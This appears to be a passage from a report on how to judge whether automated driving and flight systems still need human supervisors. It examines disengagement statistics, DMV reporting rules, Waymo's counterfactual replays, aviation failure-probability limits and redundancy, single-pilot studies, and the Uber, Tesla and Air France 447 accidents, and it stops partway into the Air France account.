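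Takeovers became much less frequent during the trainees' first 400 kilometres of remote driving and then levelled off. Hans and Adamy attribute this to learning, which is likely, but the safety drivers may also have grown more comfortable with trainees they had watched for hours. We can't separate these explanations from the number of takeovers alone, whether the driver is a human or a machine.

### Who noticed the problem

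Hong and colleagues treat a lower disengagement rate as a sign that a car's AI is more reliable. They analysed two years of reports, up to November 2019, and found rates ranging from one disengagement per 12,100 miles for Waymo to one per 1,700 for Zoox. The rate is defensible as a rough measure of how often the software needs help, but Zhao and colleagues argue that using it to measure safety is wrong and potentially dangerous.

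Disengagements differ in who noticed the problem. In a passive disengagement, the car detects a fault or a dangerous situation and hands over to the driver. In an active disengagement, the driver decides to take over although the car has detected nothing wrong. Counting the two together can make a safer car look worse.

Suppose a car develops 100 faults in a million miles. It detects 40 of them and its driver notices half of the other 60, so the log contains 70 disengagements and 30 faults go unnoticed. Engineers then improve the car's self-checks so that it detects 90 of the 100 faults, and the driver notices half of the remaining 10. Disengagements rise to 95 and unnoticed faults fall to 5, so anyone ranking cars by disengagements would rate the improved version below the earlier one.

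Zhao and colleagues say imperfect supervision adds noise in both directions, since needless takeovers inflate the intervention count and unnoticed dangers go uncounted. These errors need not cancel out. As drivers get used to a car, they may make fewer needless takeovers and miss more real dangers, both of which lower the count even if the car stays the same. Zhao and colleagues also warn that treating the intervention rate as a safety indicator gives companies an incentive to improve the rate instead of safety.

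A falling trend also doesn't guarantee that the latest software is safe. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted standard models of software reliability to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports. After they corrected the models for past forecasting errors, the models predicted future disengagements well. The researchers recommend using such forecasts to plan tests but not to judge safety, because a forecast can't reflect a bad update until new failures occur.

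The delay can be long because dangerous events are a small part of the log. A fleet might log 50 disengagements per million miles, of which 5 prevented a crash. If an update doubles the number of dangerous errors and the drivers catch the same share as before, the log rises to 55. A count of 50 typically varies by about 7 from chance alone, so nobody would notice the increase after a million miles. It would take more than 5 million miles for the rise to stand out clearly, and Waymo's 2025 report covers only 3.3 million. The fleet's operator could find the problem much sooner by examining each event, so detailed logs are worth keeping even if the total means little.

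### What replaced disengagement reports

The DMV accepted most of these criticisms. It explained that it removed disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had argued that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons and had less to do with safety than the alternatives. The new rules replace the annual count with several measures:

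- **System failures.** During tests with a driver, the company reports each time the driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilizations.** The company reports when a driverless vehicle becomes immobilized.
- **Hard braking.** The company reports when a test car in autonomous mode brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more.
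- **Mileage, crashes and violations.** Companies also report monthly miles, crashes under the federal reporting standard, and notices that police issue for traffic violations.

The braking threshold is about half the acceleration of gravity. A car slowing sharply from 35 miles an hour to 28 would just meet it. Sensors can measure hard braking, so nobody has to judge whether the event was important, as they would with a disengagement. Counting hard braking also captures some dangerous moments when the driver did nothing. The DMV raised the threshold during consultation to avoid counting harmless manoeuvres that might show a car responding appropriately.

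Even so, a hard-braking count includes both good and bad driving. Braking for a child who runs into the road and braking for a shadow can produce the same speed trace. Companies must report the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and how fast the car was approaching it, which should help distinguish the two. But the DMV dropped a proposed requirement to describe everything that contributed to each event, because it would have required a lot of manual work. A company could also reduce its count by making its cars brake more gently, even where they ought to brake hard.

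A larger gap in the measure is that it may miss takeovers that happen because the system misreads the road. If a car fails to brake for a stalled lorry and the driver takes over, the event does not count as hard braking in autonomous mode. It should be reported as a system failure, but only if the company regards it as a malfunction or degradation. A broken camera clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the event qualifies when a working camera and working software mistake the lorry for an overhead sign. The reporting form allows software issues and other road users' actions as causes, so a company could include such errors. If it reads the rule narrowly, its reports will omit some of the takeovers that matter most in deciding whether the driver can be removed.

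The new rules fix some of the old faults by removing most precautionary takeovers from the count, replacing annual reports with monthly ones for testing, and extending several of the measures to deployed service. Outsiders can also use the coordinates of each failure or braking event to see what kind of road it happened on, though they would need mileage by road type to calculate comparable rates. None of the measures shows how many errors a driver missed or what would have happened if a driver had not taken over.

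### Replaying a takeover without the driver

Schwall and colleagues used counterfactual simulation, or replay, to estimate whether the car would have collided with another road user if the driver had not taken over. Waymo gave its driving software the car's recordings of its position, speed and surroundings from before the takeover, let the software continue driving in simulation, and checked for collisions.

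An overlap in the simulation doesn't always mean there would have been a crash, because other people would have reacted differently if the Waymo car had behaved differently. In the paper's example, a Waymo car begins to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. Its driver sees that the pedestrian isn't crossing, takes over and resumes speed, so the car behind never slows. If the simulation lets the Waymo car keep braking but replays the car behind exactly as recorded, the two collide. Waymo therefore reruns the simulation with a model of how the following driver would have responded.

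The results covered 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 and 65,000 miles without them in 2019 and 2020. Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts, 19 with a safety driver and one without, and simulated replays produced contacts in another 27 cases. According to the simulation, removing the safety drivers would have raised contacts over the same miles from 19 to 46. In two of the 19, the safety driver had made the contact milder.

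This is much closer to an unsupervised failure rate than the number of takeovers is, because it includes only the disengagements in which the driver made a difference, fewer than 0.1% of the total. However, dividing 19 by 46 doesn't give the drivers' miss rate, because most of the actual contacts were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car, often while it was stopped. A more attentive safety driver could have done little about those.

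Nearly all the contacts, actual and simulated, involved a mistake by someone else. In four of the simulated crashes, another car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right with its signal on. The software may not have been legally at fault, but the safety driver avoided the crash in all four cases. When deciding whether to remove the driver, it matters whether someone would have been hit as well as who would have been to blame.

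The answer also depends on the simulation's assumptions. Waymo's models gave each road user a single response, although real reaction times vary and a small difference can determine whether two cars touch. A driver at 40 miles an hour who reacts half a second later travels another 29 feet before braking. In one simulated head-on crash, Waymo assumed that a driver coming the wrong way late at night was too impaired or tired to react at all. If the driver had reacted, there might have been no crash. Waymo's models are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how much the total would change under other reasonable assumptions.

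Waymo replayed each event with the software that the car was running at the time. Engineers had already used the 2019 takeovers to improve newer software, so replaying the same events with that software would not have been a fair test. The results therefore describe the cars of 2019.

Replay also covers only a few seconds, so if a driver takes over well before roadworks, the simulation may end before the car reaches them. And because replay starts from a takeover, it can't reveal a dangerous error that the driver missed and that luckily did no harm.

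Schwall and colleagues found no actual or simulated crash in which they expected severe or life-threatening injuries. That is encouraging, but 6.1 million miles is a short distance for such rare events, and replaying takeovers in simulation gets more information from each one without adding miles. Even if every simulation was correct, by the rule of three the unsupervised rate could be as high as one such crash every 2 million miles. At that rate, if each crash killed one person, the death rate would be about 45 times the human rate.

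### Cars that people own

Privately owned cars cover far more miles than test fleets, but nobody has to report their takeovers to California, so the best evidence comes from cars with recording equipment. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 models of car, from their own recordings around Tampa and from volunteers. All the cars carried openpilot, an add-on that can either drive the car or record while the manufacturer's system drives. The manufacturer's system was driving in about two-thirds of the takeovers.

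Wang and Zhou reviewed the videos and kept only 6,206 takeovers, or 38% of the times drivers switched the system off. Most of the rest were planned actions that the system could not handle, such as turning, changing lanes or stopping at a red light, and some were unclear. An automatic count would have included all of these cases. Many of the takeovers they kept were probably not needed for safety either.

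One result suggests what prompts drivers to take over. Wang and Zhou modelled how drivers brake behind another car after a takeover, then applied the model to the seconds before it. Drivers were more likely to take over when the assisted car let the gap ahead close faster than the modelled driver would have. Some may have been preventing a crash, while others may have been reacting to a car that brakes later than they would. An intervention rate therefore partly measures how differently the machine and its supervisor drive.

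The risk of a collision can keep rising after the driver takes over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision, meaning the time left before impact at the current closing speed, was lower in the five seconds after switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after switch-off. Taking over did not necessarily make things worse, because braking takes time to work and the gap might have closed further without it. But a crash count limited to moments when the assistance was on would leave out some crashes that began to develop while it was on.

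The recordings can't provide an intervention rate for consumer cars in general. They centre on takeovers instead of sampling all driving, and people who install recording equipment and share their trips are unlikely to be typical owners.

Figures from manufacturers have a different weakness, because they depend on where owners use the system. Tesla, for example, has published the average distance its customers drive between crashes while using its supervised system. Even if the data include every crash, this is a supervised failure rate. Suppose people crash once per million miles on motorways and once per 250,000 miles in cities, with or without the system. If owners do 80% of their assisted driving on motorways but only 30% of all their driving there, the assisted miles will have about half as many crashes per mile as the owners' driving overall. Newer cars and more careful owners can widen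 this gap. A fair comparison would match roads, cars and drivers, and would count crashes in the seconds after a takeover.

Owners have also pooled their own logs of takeovers, but they choose whether to take part, which trips to log and which takeovers to call critical. The group can also change over time. For example, 100 owners might all drive the same distance, half where the system needs a takeover every 20 miles and half where it needs one every 200. Together they would average 36 miles between takeovers. If 40 of the owners with frequent takeovers stopped using the system out of frustration, the average for the remaining 60 would rise to 80 miles, and the system would appear to have improved even though the software hadn't changed. Following the same owners on the same routes from one software version to the next would avoid most of this problem.

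## Aircraft autopilots and the pilots who watch them

An airliner's autopilot often flies for all but a few minutes of a journey, and airlines have very few accidents. Airlines achieved that safety record with two pilots on board, so it doesn't show what would happen without them.

### What the pilots do while the autopilot flies

If the autopilot steers for 110 minutes of a two-hour flight, it does 92% of the steering, but the pilots decide where the aircraft should go. Before departure they enter the route into the flight management system, a computer that guides the autopilot, and they usually have to change it later. According to the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), only one flight in ten goes as the crew originally planned and entered it. The working group, which included regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, took this figure from a programme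 in which observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights.

Pilots also choose the autopilot's modes, and a correctly working autopilot in the wrong mode can endanger the aircraft. In vertical speed mode, for example, the autopilot tries to hold whatever climb rate the pilot sets. In thin air the engines may not be able to sustain that rate, and the aircraft loses speed as it climbs. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that pilots sometimes select a mode without knowing enough to foresee such consequences. Modes can also change without a direct command, for instance when the aircraft can't hold the vertical path the computer has calculated.

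An autopilot may disconnect and leave the pilots to fly by hand if a sensor fails or the aircraft leaves the conditions it can handle. The autopilot's record therefore omits some of the hardest minutes of flying. This is the human filter pitfall that Koopman, Kane and Black described for cars, except that the autopilot sometimes does the filtering itself.

### One in a billion

Aircraft certification sets numerical limits on failure, and the strictest, one in a billion per flight hour, can look like proof that the machine no longer needs a pilot. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for manufacturers of large aircraft, explains the limits and sorts "failure conditions" by severity. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all cockpit displays, that results from one or more failures or errors. Conditions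 with worse effects must be rarer.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to work reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
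| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses matching terms. The limits are order-of-magnitude figures, and for the two strictest, the FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Because analysing every hazard together was impractical, it assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, one per billion flight hours.

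The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. An aircraft with 100 such conditions, all at the limit, would have a catastrophic failure every 10 million hours on average. With 300, it would have one every 3.3 million hours. The FAA states that the numbers are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

The rule covers only systems and equipment, while other rules govern the airframe's strength and how the aircraft handles. Engineers don't calculate a probability for mistakes in requirements, design or software. Exhaustively testing a complex system is impossible or impractical, so the FAA accepts a disciplined development process as assurance that engineers have found and corrected such mistakes. The process must be more rigorous where the consequences of a mistake would be worse. This is a reasonable response to the limits on testing that Littlewood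 and Strigini described, but it doesn't measure a failure rate.

The calculations usually include the pilot, which matters most for the question of removing him. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. If specialists judge that the crew will recognise a failure and can deal with it without excessive workload or exceptional skill, the manufacturer may assume in its analysis that they will do so, which means assuming a miss rate of zero.

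A manufacturer can classify a failure as major if it gives the crew a significant but manageable amount of extra work. Such a failure may happen as often as once per 100,000 hours. If the same failure would destroy an aircraft without pilots, it would count as catastrophic and would have to be 10,000 times rarer. An airliner can therefore meet every failure-rate limit and still be unfit to fly without a crew.

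The assumption about the crew can also be wrong. The FAA tells manufacturers to check that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it and that they have a reasonable chance of responding in time. It also says crew action should not replace good design. The 2024 guidance puts more weight on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, which Congress required in 2020 after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

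### Three computers and one shared fault

No manufacturer can show that a single computer will fail less than once in a billion hours, so engineers try to reach that figure by combining several less reliable computers. Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers, any one of which can fly it alone. Before take-off, the crew confirms that all three work. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail during the flight is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion.

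Suppose instead that one failure in 100 comes from a cause that stops all three computers, such as a fire in the compartment they share or a fault in their common software. The chance of losing all three is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the limit. Adding a fourth computer would make the independent failures a thousand times less likely to coincide but would barely change the total. Shared causes could account for at most one computer failure in a million before they alone exceeded the limit of one in a billion. At one failure every 1,000 hours, a million failures would take a billion computer-hours, so nobody could confirm such a small share from experience.

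Aviation rules deal with this mainly by prohibition. Under the FAA guidance, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, and failures count as single if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent of one another. Engineers look for connections between them in three ways:

- They examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours.
- They study outside events, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or lightning, that could disable several systems together.
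- They look for errors in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect every copy.

These searches can miss things. On a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005, a software anomaly let readings from an accelerometer with a known fault reach the primary flight computer, the autopilot and other systems, so the autopilot couldn't serve as an independent check. The aircraft left its normal flight attitude, and its manuals gave the crew no specific instructions for the problem. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group lists this among the rare cases in which pilots had to rely on their own knowledge, skill and experience.

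A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. If a main system fails once per million hours and its backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of already being broken, both are unavailable about once in a billion hours. The FAA accepts 1 in 1,000 as a limit for hidden failures. If the backup breaks once per 100,000 hours, technicians would have to check it every 100 hours to stay within that limit. If they left it unchecked for 10,000 hours, it would have nearly a 1 in 10 chance of being broken by the end, and the risk of losing both systems would then be about 100 times as high.

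Pilots serve as a backup to the autopilot, but a pilot who has lost the ability to fly by hand looks the same as one who hasn't until the autopilot disconnects. Airlines therefore test pilots regularly in simulators, although many trainers told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group that the tests were inadequate. The exercises are well known and repetitive, so a pilot can pass them without being able to handle anything else. Safety drivers may need similar tests, using failures they don't expect.

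### Landing in fog

Automatic landing is the part of airline flying in which a pilot's job is most like a safety driver's, because both have only seconds to respond. An airliner descending at 12 feet a second covers the last 100 feet in about eight seconds. In Category III conditions, the lowest visibilities in which airliners land, the pilots may see the runway only at the last moment, so they can do little if the system fails.

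Engineers distinguish between fail-passive and fail-operational autopilots. The FAA circular *AC 120-28B* (1977) defines a fail-passive system as one in which, after any single failure, the aircraft should not move significantly off its approach path or sink below it, the pilot should be able to manage the controls easily, and the failure should be obvious. The pilot then has to take over, and will often climb away and try again or divert. A fail-operational system has enough redundancy to complete the landing after a failure.

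With a fail-operational system, the crew uses an "alert height". If one of the redundant parts fails above that height, they abandon the approach. Below it, the remaining parts can finish the landing. Under EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), an aircraft whose system also controls the rudder pedals should be able to land or climb away without the pilot taking control if an engine fails at any point down to touchdown.

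EASA also limits the probability of completely losing a fail-operational system below the alert height. How strict such a limit needs to be depends on the effects of the loss. Under the general severity scheme, a loss that would probably destroy the aircraft may happen no more than about once in a billion landings. If the pilots could still land or climb away, though under great strain, the loss would be classed as hazardous and the limit would be one in 10 million. The failure of a fail-passive system must not disturb the aircraft, because the pilot has to be able to recover.

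Two rules in the FAA guidance stop a manufacturer from making a short, dangerous phase of flight look safer than it is. The first requires a failure confined to one phase to meet the limit for that phase. Suppose a landing system fails catastrophically five times per billion landings and the average flight lasts five hours. Averaged over the flight, that is one failure per billion hours, which would meet the limit. The FAA instead divides the probability per flight by one hour, which gives five failures per billion hours and exceeds the limit.

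Under the second rule, a manufacturer should normally assume that the aircraft will meet the weather it is designed for, including Category III conditions. If only one landing in 100 takes place in fog, the manufacturer can't claim a failure rate 100 times lower on that basis.

The short exposure still makes the target easier to reach. One channel that breaks once per 100,000 hours has about a 1 in 45 million chance of breaking during any given eight seconds. That is too high for a catastrophic failure, but a second, independent channel would bring the combined chance far below one in a billion. A car on an hour's drive has to work for 450 times as long.

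Radio signals from the ground also make automatic landing easier, because the system doesn't have to find the runway in a camera image. The FAA's *AC 20-191*, its current guidance on equipment for low-visibility landings, is written for aircraft that follow these signals. Automatic landing shows that engineers can stop relying on a person for a well-defined task lasting a few seconds. They did this by specifying what had to keep working after each failure, and a long run of landings without an intervention would not have been enough.

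### What observers saw on ordinary flights

Redundancy keeps most equipment failures from becoming dangerous, but pilots still deal with malfunctions often. In the cockpit observations that the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group analysed, malfunctions were a threat on 20% of normal flights and bad weather on almost 60%. A "threat" is anything that complicates a flight and could reduce safety margins. This may include a minor electrical fault with a simple checklist, so the 20% is not the share of flights that would have crashed without pilots.

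The group also found malfunctions in over half of the major incidents it reviewed but in only 15% of the accidents. The lower figure for accidents doesn't show that malfunctions are harmless, because the group treated these major incidents as cases in which the pilots had successfully dealt with the malfunction. Accident investigators list a malfunction only if it played a part, while an observer on a normal flight can note any fault the crew has to manage. The three percentages come from different kinds of record, so dividing one by another doesn't give the pilots' success rate.

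Observers also rated how well crews used automation. Problems with modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings during take-off and climb, and more than 40% of those during descent and landing. Airline procedures require crews to announce and cross-check every mode change, but this did not fully protect them. Crews avoided confusion by working out in advance what the autopilot would do. A count of interventions would not include this work, because it prevents the error from arising.

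Pilots did less well when an approach to landing became unstable, meaning that speed, height or some other measure was outside the airline's limits. Out of 1,000 such approaches, about 870 ended in a landing within all the limits and 100 in a safe landing that exceeded one, for example by touching down slightly too far along the runway. The crew broke off the approach and climbed away in only 30, and in about 29 of those they exceeded some limit during the climb, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

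Landing from an unstable approach usually works, so crews may learn that they need not break off the approach. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group gives the lack of bad consequences as one reason pilots skip procedures. The few crews who do break off must then fly a demanding manoeuvre they seldom practise. Some of them may be adding risk, like the safety driver in the earlier example who brakes hard for a plastic bag.

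### How many accidents pilots prevent

Accident statistics include the accidents that pilots cause or fail to prevent, but not the ones they prevent. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that most safety data describe things that went wrong and very few sources record pilots overcoming a problem. Someone who reads only accident reports will therefore see pilots mainly as a source of error.

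In a hypothetical set of 10 million flights, there are 10 accidents, and pilots cause 6 of them. Removing the pilots would avoid those 6 but allow any accidents they had prevented. If they had prevented 50, there would be 54 accidents without them. If they had prevented only 3, there would be 7, and passengers would be safer without pilots. The accident record is the same in both cases because it doesn't include the accidents pilots prevented.

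Even the 6 may not all disappear. More than 60% of the accident reports that the working group reviewed included a manual flying error. These errors tended to occur when taking over from the automation was difficult, as it was for the crew of Air France 447. Removing the pilots in such a case would eliminate the handling error but not the fault that made the autopilot disconnect.

Malfunctions occurred on 20% of flights, but the pilots acted in every case, so observers can't tell which malfunctions would otherwise have ended in a crash. The same is true of takeovers in a car.

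Manufacturers have some of the information needed to estimate how many crashes would happen without pilots. Under FAA guidance, when they rely on a crew's response in a safety assessment, they should consider what happens if the crew does nothing or acts late. An airline could combine those assessments with its records of how often each failure occurs. Multiplying a failure's rate by the chance that it leads to a crash if no one responds gives the expected number of crashes from that failure without pilots. Simulators could be used to test the less certain cases, much as Waymo replayed takeovers without the safety driver.

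This would work best for familiar failures with a checklist, and badly for combinations of failures that the designers did not foresee. Operators told the working group that such failures might be becoming more common as aircraft systems grow more interconnected. It would also omit problems that begin outside the aircraft, such as an unsafe instruction from a controller or a storm on the planned route. The resulting estimate would probably be too low, but more informative than either the accident record or a raw count of malfunctions.

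### Taking one pilot away

The European Union has paid for a study of whether airlines could operate with fewer pilots. EASA says the study was commissioned because of advances in automation and unmanned aircraft, possible gains in safety and efficiency, and the industry's needs. The study considered two arrangements. In "extended minimum crew operations", both pilots would fly the take-off and landing, but one would rest during parts of the cruise while the other stayed at the controls. In "single-pilot operations", one pilot might fly the whole journey alone.

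A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre finished the work in June 2025. It concluded that safety equivalent to that of a normal crew "can currently not be demonstrated" for the first arrangement, as quoted in African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that today's cockpits could not adequately reduce the risks from incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots.

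Some of the coverage overstated the finding. Failing to demonstrate equal safety does not prove that the reduced crew would be less safe, so the headline's "rules out" is too strong. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports more carefully that EASA needs more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead. The study used current cockpits as its reference, so a cockpit designed for one person might do better. EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* carries a notice that it expresses the opinion of the outside organisation that wrote it.

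The study found that the second pilot matters during cruise for reasons besides correcting the autopilot, such as being there if the first pilot falls ill or makes a mistake. This is striking because cruise is usually the quietest part of a flight and the easiest for an autopilot, so it would be the obvious place to remove a supervisor if a low intervention rate were enough.

A second pilot makes it less likely that nobody in the cockpit is alert. Suppose each pilot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dozing off at some point in an hour. If these events were independent, both would doze off in the same hour about once in a million hours. With one pilot resting elsewhere, the cockpit would be without an alert pilot about once in 1,000 hours, unless an alarm or the resting colleague helped. But the two pilots' lapses are not independent, because both may be tired on the same overnight flight and a loss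 of cabin pressure affects both.

Pilots' unions see the proposal as commercially motivated. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) argues that the first arrangement is meant to stretch flying-time limits by giving pilots longer rests in the air, and that the industry intends single-pilot flying as the next step. The unions' objection about losing cross-checks agrees with what the study found, though they also have jobs to protect. In a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots welcomed the result as support for their concerns but acknowledged that it was "not a final verdict".

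Manufacturers have not dropped the idea of single-pilot flying. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) predicted that Airbus would continue its research. To make single-pilot flying acceptable, a manufacturer would have to ensure that the pilot's incapacitation, like a computer failure, could not by itself destroy the aircraft.

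Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that entered service on small aircraft in 2020, can choose an airport, fly there and land if the pilot is incapacitated. Such a system is worth having even if it is much less reliable than an airliner would need for routine use. If it succeeded 95 times in 100, it would save most of the aircraft that would otherwise crash, but it would crash one flight in 20 if it were the normal way to land. A good record in emergencies would therefore not by itself justify removing a healthy pilot.

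### How far the comparison with cars goes

The biggest difference between airline pilots and safety drivers is how long they have to respond. A crew at cruising altitude has minutes, which a safety driver rarely does. The safety driver's situation is closer to the last 100 feet of a landing in fog, where aviation engineers rely on the pilot as little as they can.

Airline pilots also practise failures and take regular tests, while most car owners do neither. Test companies can narrow this gap for safety drivers and can put a second person in the car, but that person may not catch every mistake. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that pilots sometimes fail to catch each other's data-entry errors, and that this can lead to incidents and accidents.

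Airliners also fly in a more orderly environment. Controllers keep them apart, pilots follow published routes and runways are closed to the public, while a car has to deal with cyclists, roadworks and people who step into the road. But a car, unlike an aircraft, can usually stop. If a self-driving car detects a fault, pulling over may be enough, so it may not need to continue normally after every failure as a fail-operational landing system does.

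But a car can pull over only if it detects the problem. The redundancy arithmetic works best for parts that break, because one computer can detect that another has stopped or produces a different output. Many of a self-driving car's hazardous errors happen while every part is working. If the software misclassifies a trailer as an overhead sign, three computers running the same software will probably all make the same error.

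Aviation rules also treat a missing warning as a failure. If a system failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the FAA guidance requires the combination of that failure and a missing warning to be as rare as any other catastrophic condition. A safety driver has no such protection against a perception error.

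## Accidents that happened under human supervision

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 because of a perception error. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at 39 miles an hour. The car's software had been tracking her for more than five seconds. The safety driver was looking down towards her phone.

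### The Uber test car in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
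|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane, plans to steer round it | |
| 1.2 | Expects a collision, holds off braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm, plans a gradual slowdown | |
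| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no danger. It relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory-fitted system avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact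 speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Uber required the driver to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but her phone was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, so if the system had made an error at a random moment, there was about a one in three chance that she would have been looking away. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without consequence.

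About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Responding to such warnings is roughly what SAE International's Level 3 requires of a user, but her job was to catch errors that came with no warning.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and concluded that this would likely have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. An attentive driver could still have crashed, as more than a quarter of the drivers in the Volvo track experiments did with about as much time and their eyes on the road. Uber also expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something, which left them even less time to respond.

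The driver had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times. If each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, the fleet had driven about 560,000 miles on it. By the rule of three, driving that far without a death is still compatible with a death rate nearly 500 times the rate for human driving.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road. It said the contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency. Five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second person from its test cars so that it could run more of them. Supervisors rarely reviewed videos of the drivers, though their checks caught 18 people breaking the phone ban in under a year.

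### A Tesla that steered out of its lane

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, hit a barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes an error that lasted about six seconds. The car was following another at around 65 miles an hour when it steered left into the paved triangle between the main road and an exit lane. Two seconds later it no longer detected a car ahead and began accelerating towards its set speed of 75, reaching 71 by the time it hit the barrier.

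The car gave no collision warning and did not brake, because Tesla had not designed its collision-avoidance system to detect such a barrier. The driver was supposed to notice the swerve and steer back, but he neither steered nor braked. A game was active on his phone, and the NTSB concluded that it had probably distracted him, although investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone.

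The driver already knew about this fault. On two earlier commutes, the second four days before the crash, the car had swerved left, apparently in the same place. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected it within two seconds. After the second swerve he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the median again. The experiments on first failures don't explain this crash, because he had seen, understood and corrected the error before missing it the next time investigators know it occurred.

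Tesla checked drivers' attention by sensing whether they applied force to the steering wheel. In these conditions, the first visual reminder came after three minutes without any force, so the check could not catch a six-second lapse. The NTSB named Autopilot's steering, together with the driver's distraction and over-reliance, as the probable cause of the crash, and Tesla's ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor.

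Eleven days earlier, another car had crushed the crash cushion in front of the barrier, and the state had not replaced it. The NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

NHTSA later examined whether inattention was a wider problem among Autopilot drivers. In an investigation it closed in April 2024, it reviewed 956 crashes and found 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for a car that let them rely on it so much. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more controls and alerts, and NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate.

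The problem extends beyond Tesla. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* concludes from several investigations that drivers can disengage for long periods and that monitoring the steering wheel is inadequate. NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* covers two crashes in 2024 in which cars using partial automation hit stopped vehicles. In one of them, a fatal crash in Philadelphia, NTSB examined the limits of driver monitoring and found deficiencies in how Ford had implemented its system.

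### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. Within four and a half minutes, the Airbus A330 fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board (AeroSafety World, 2012). The pilots had noticed the problem immediately and had several minutes to deal with it.

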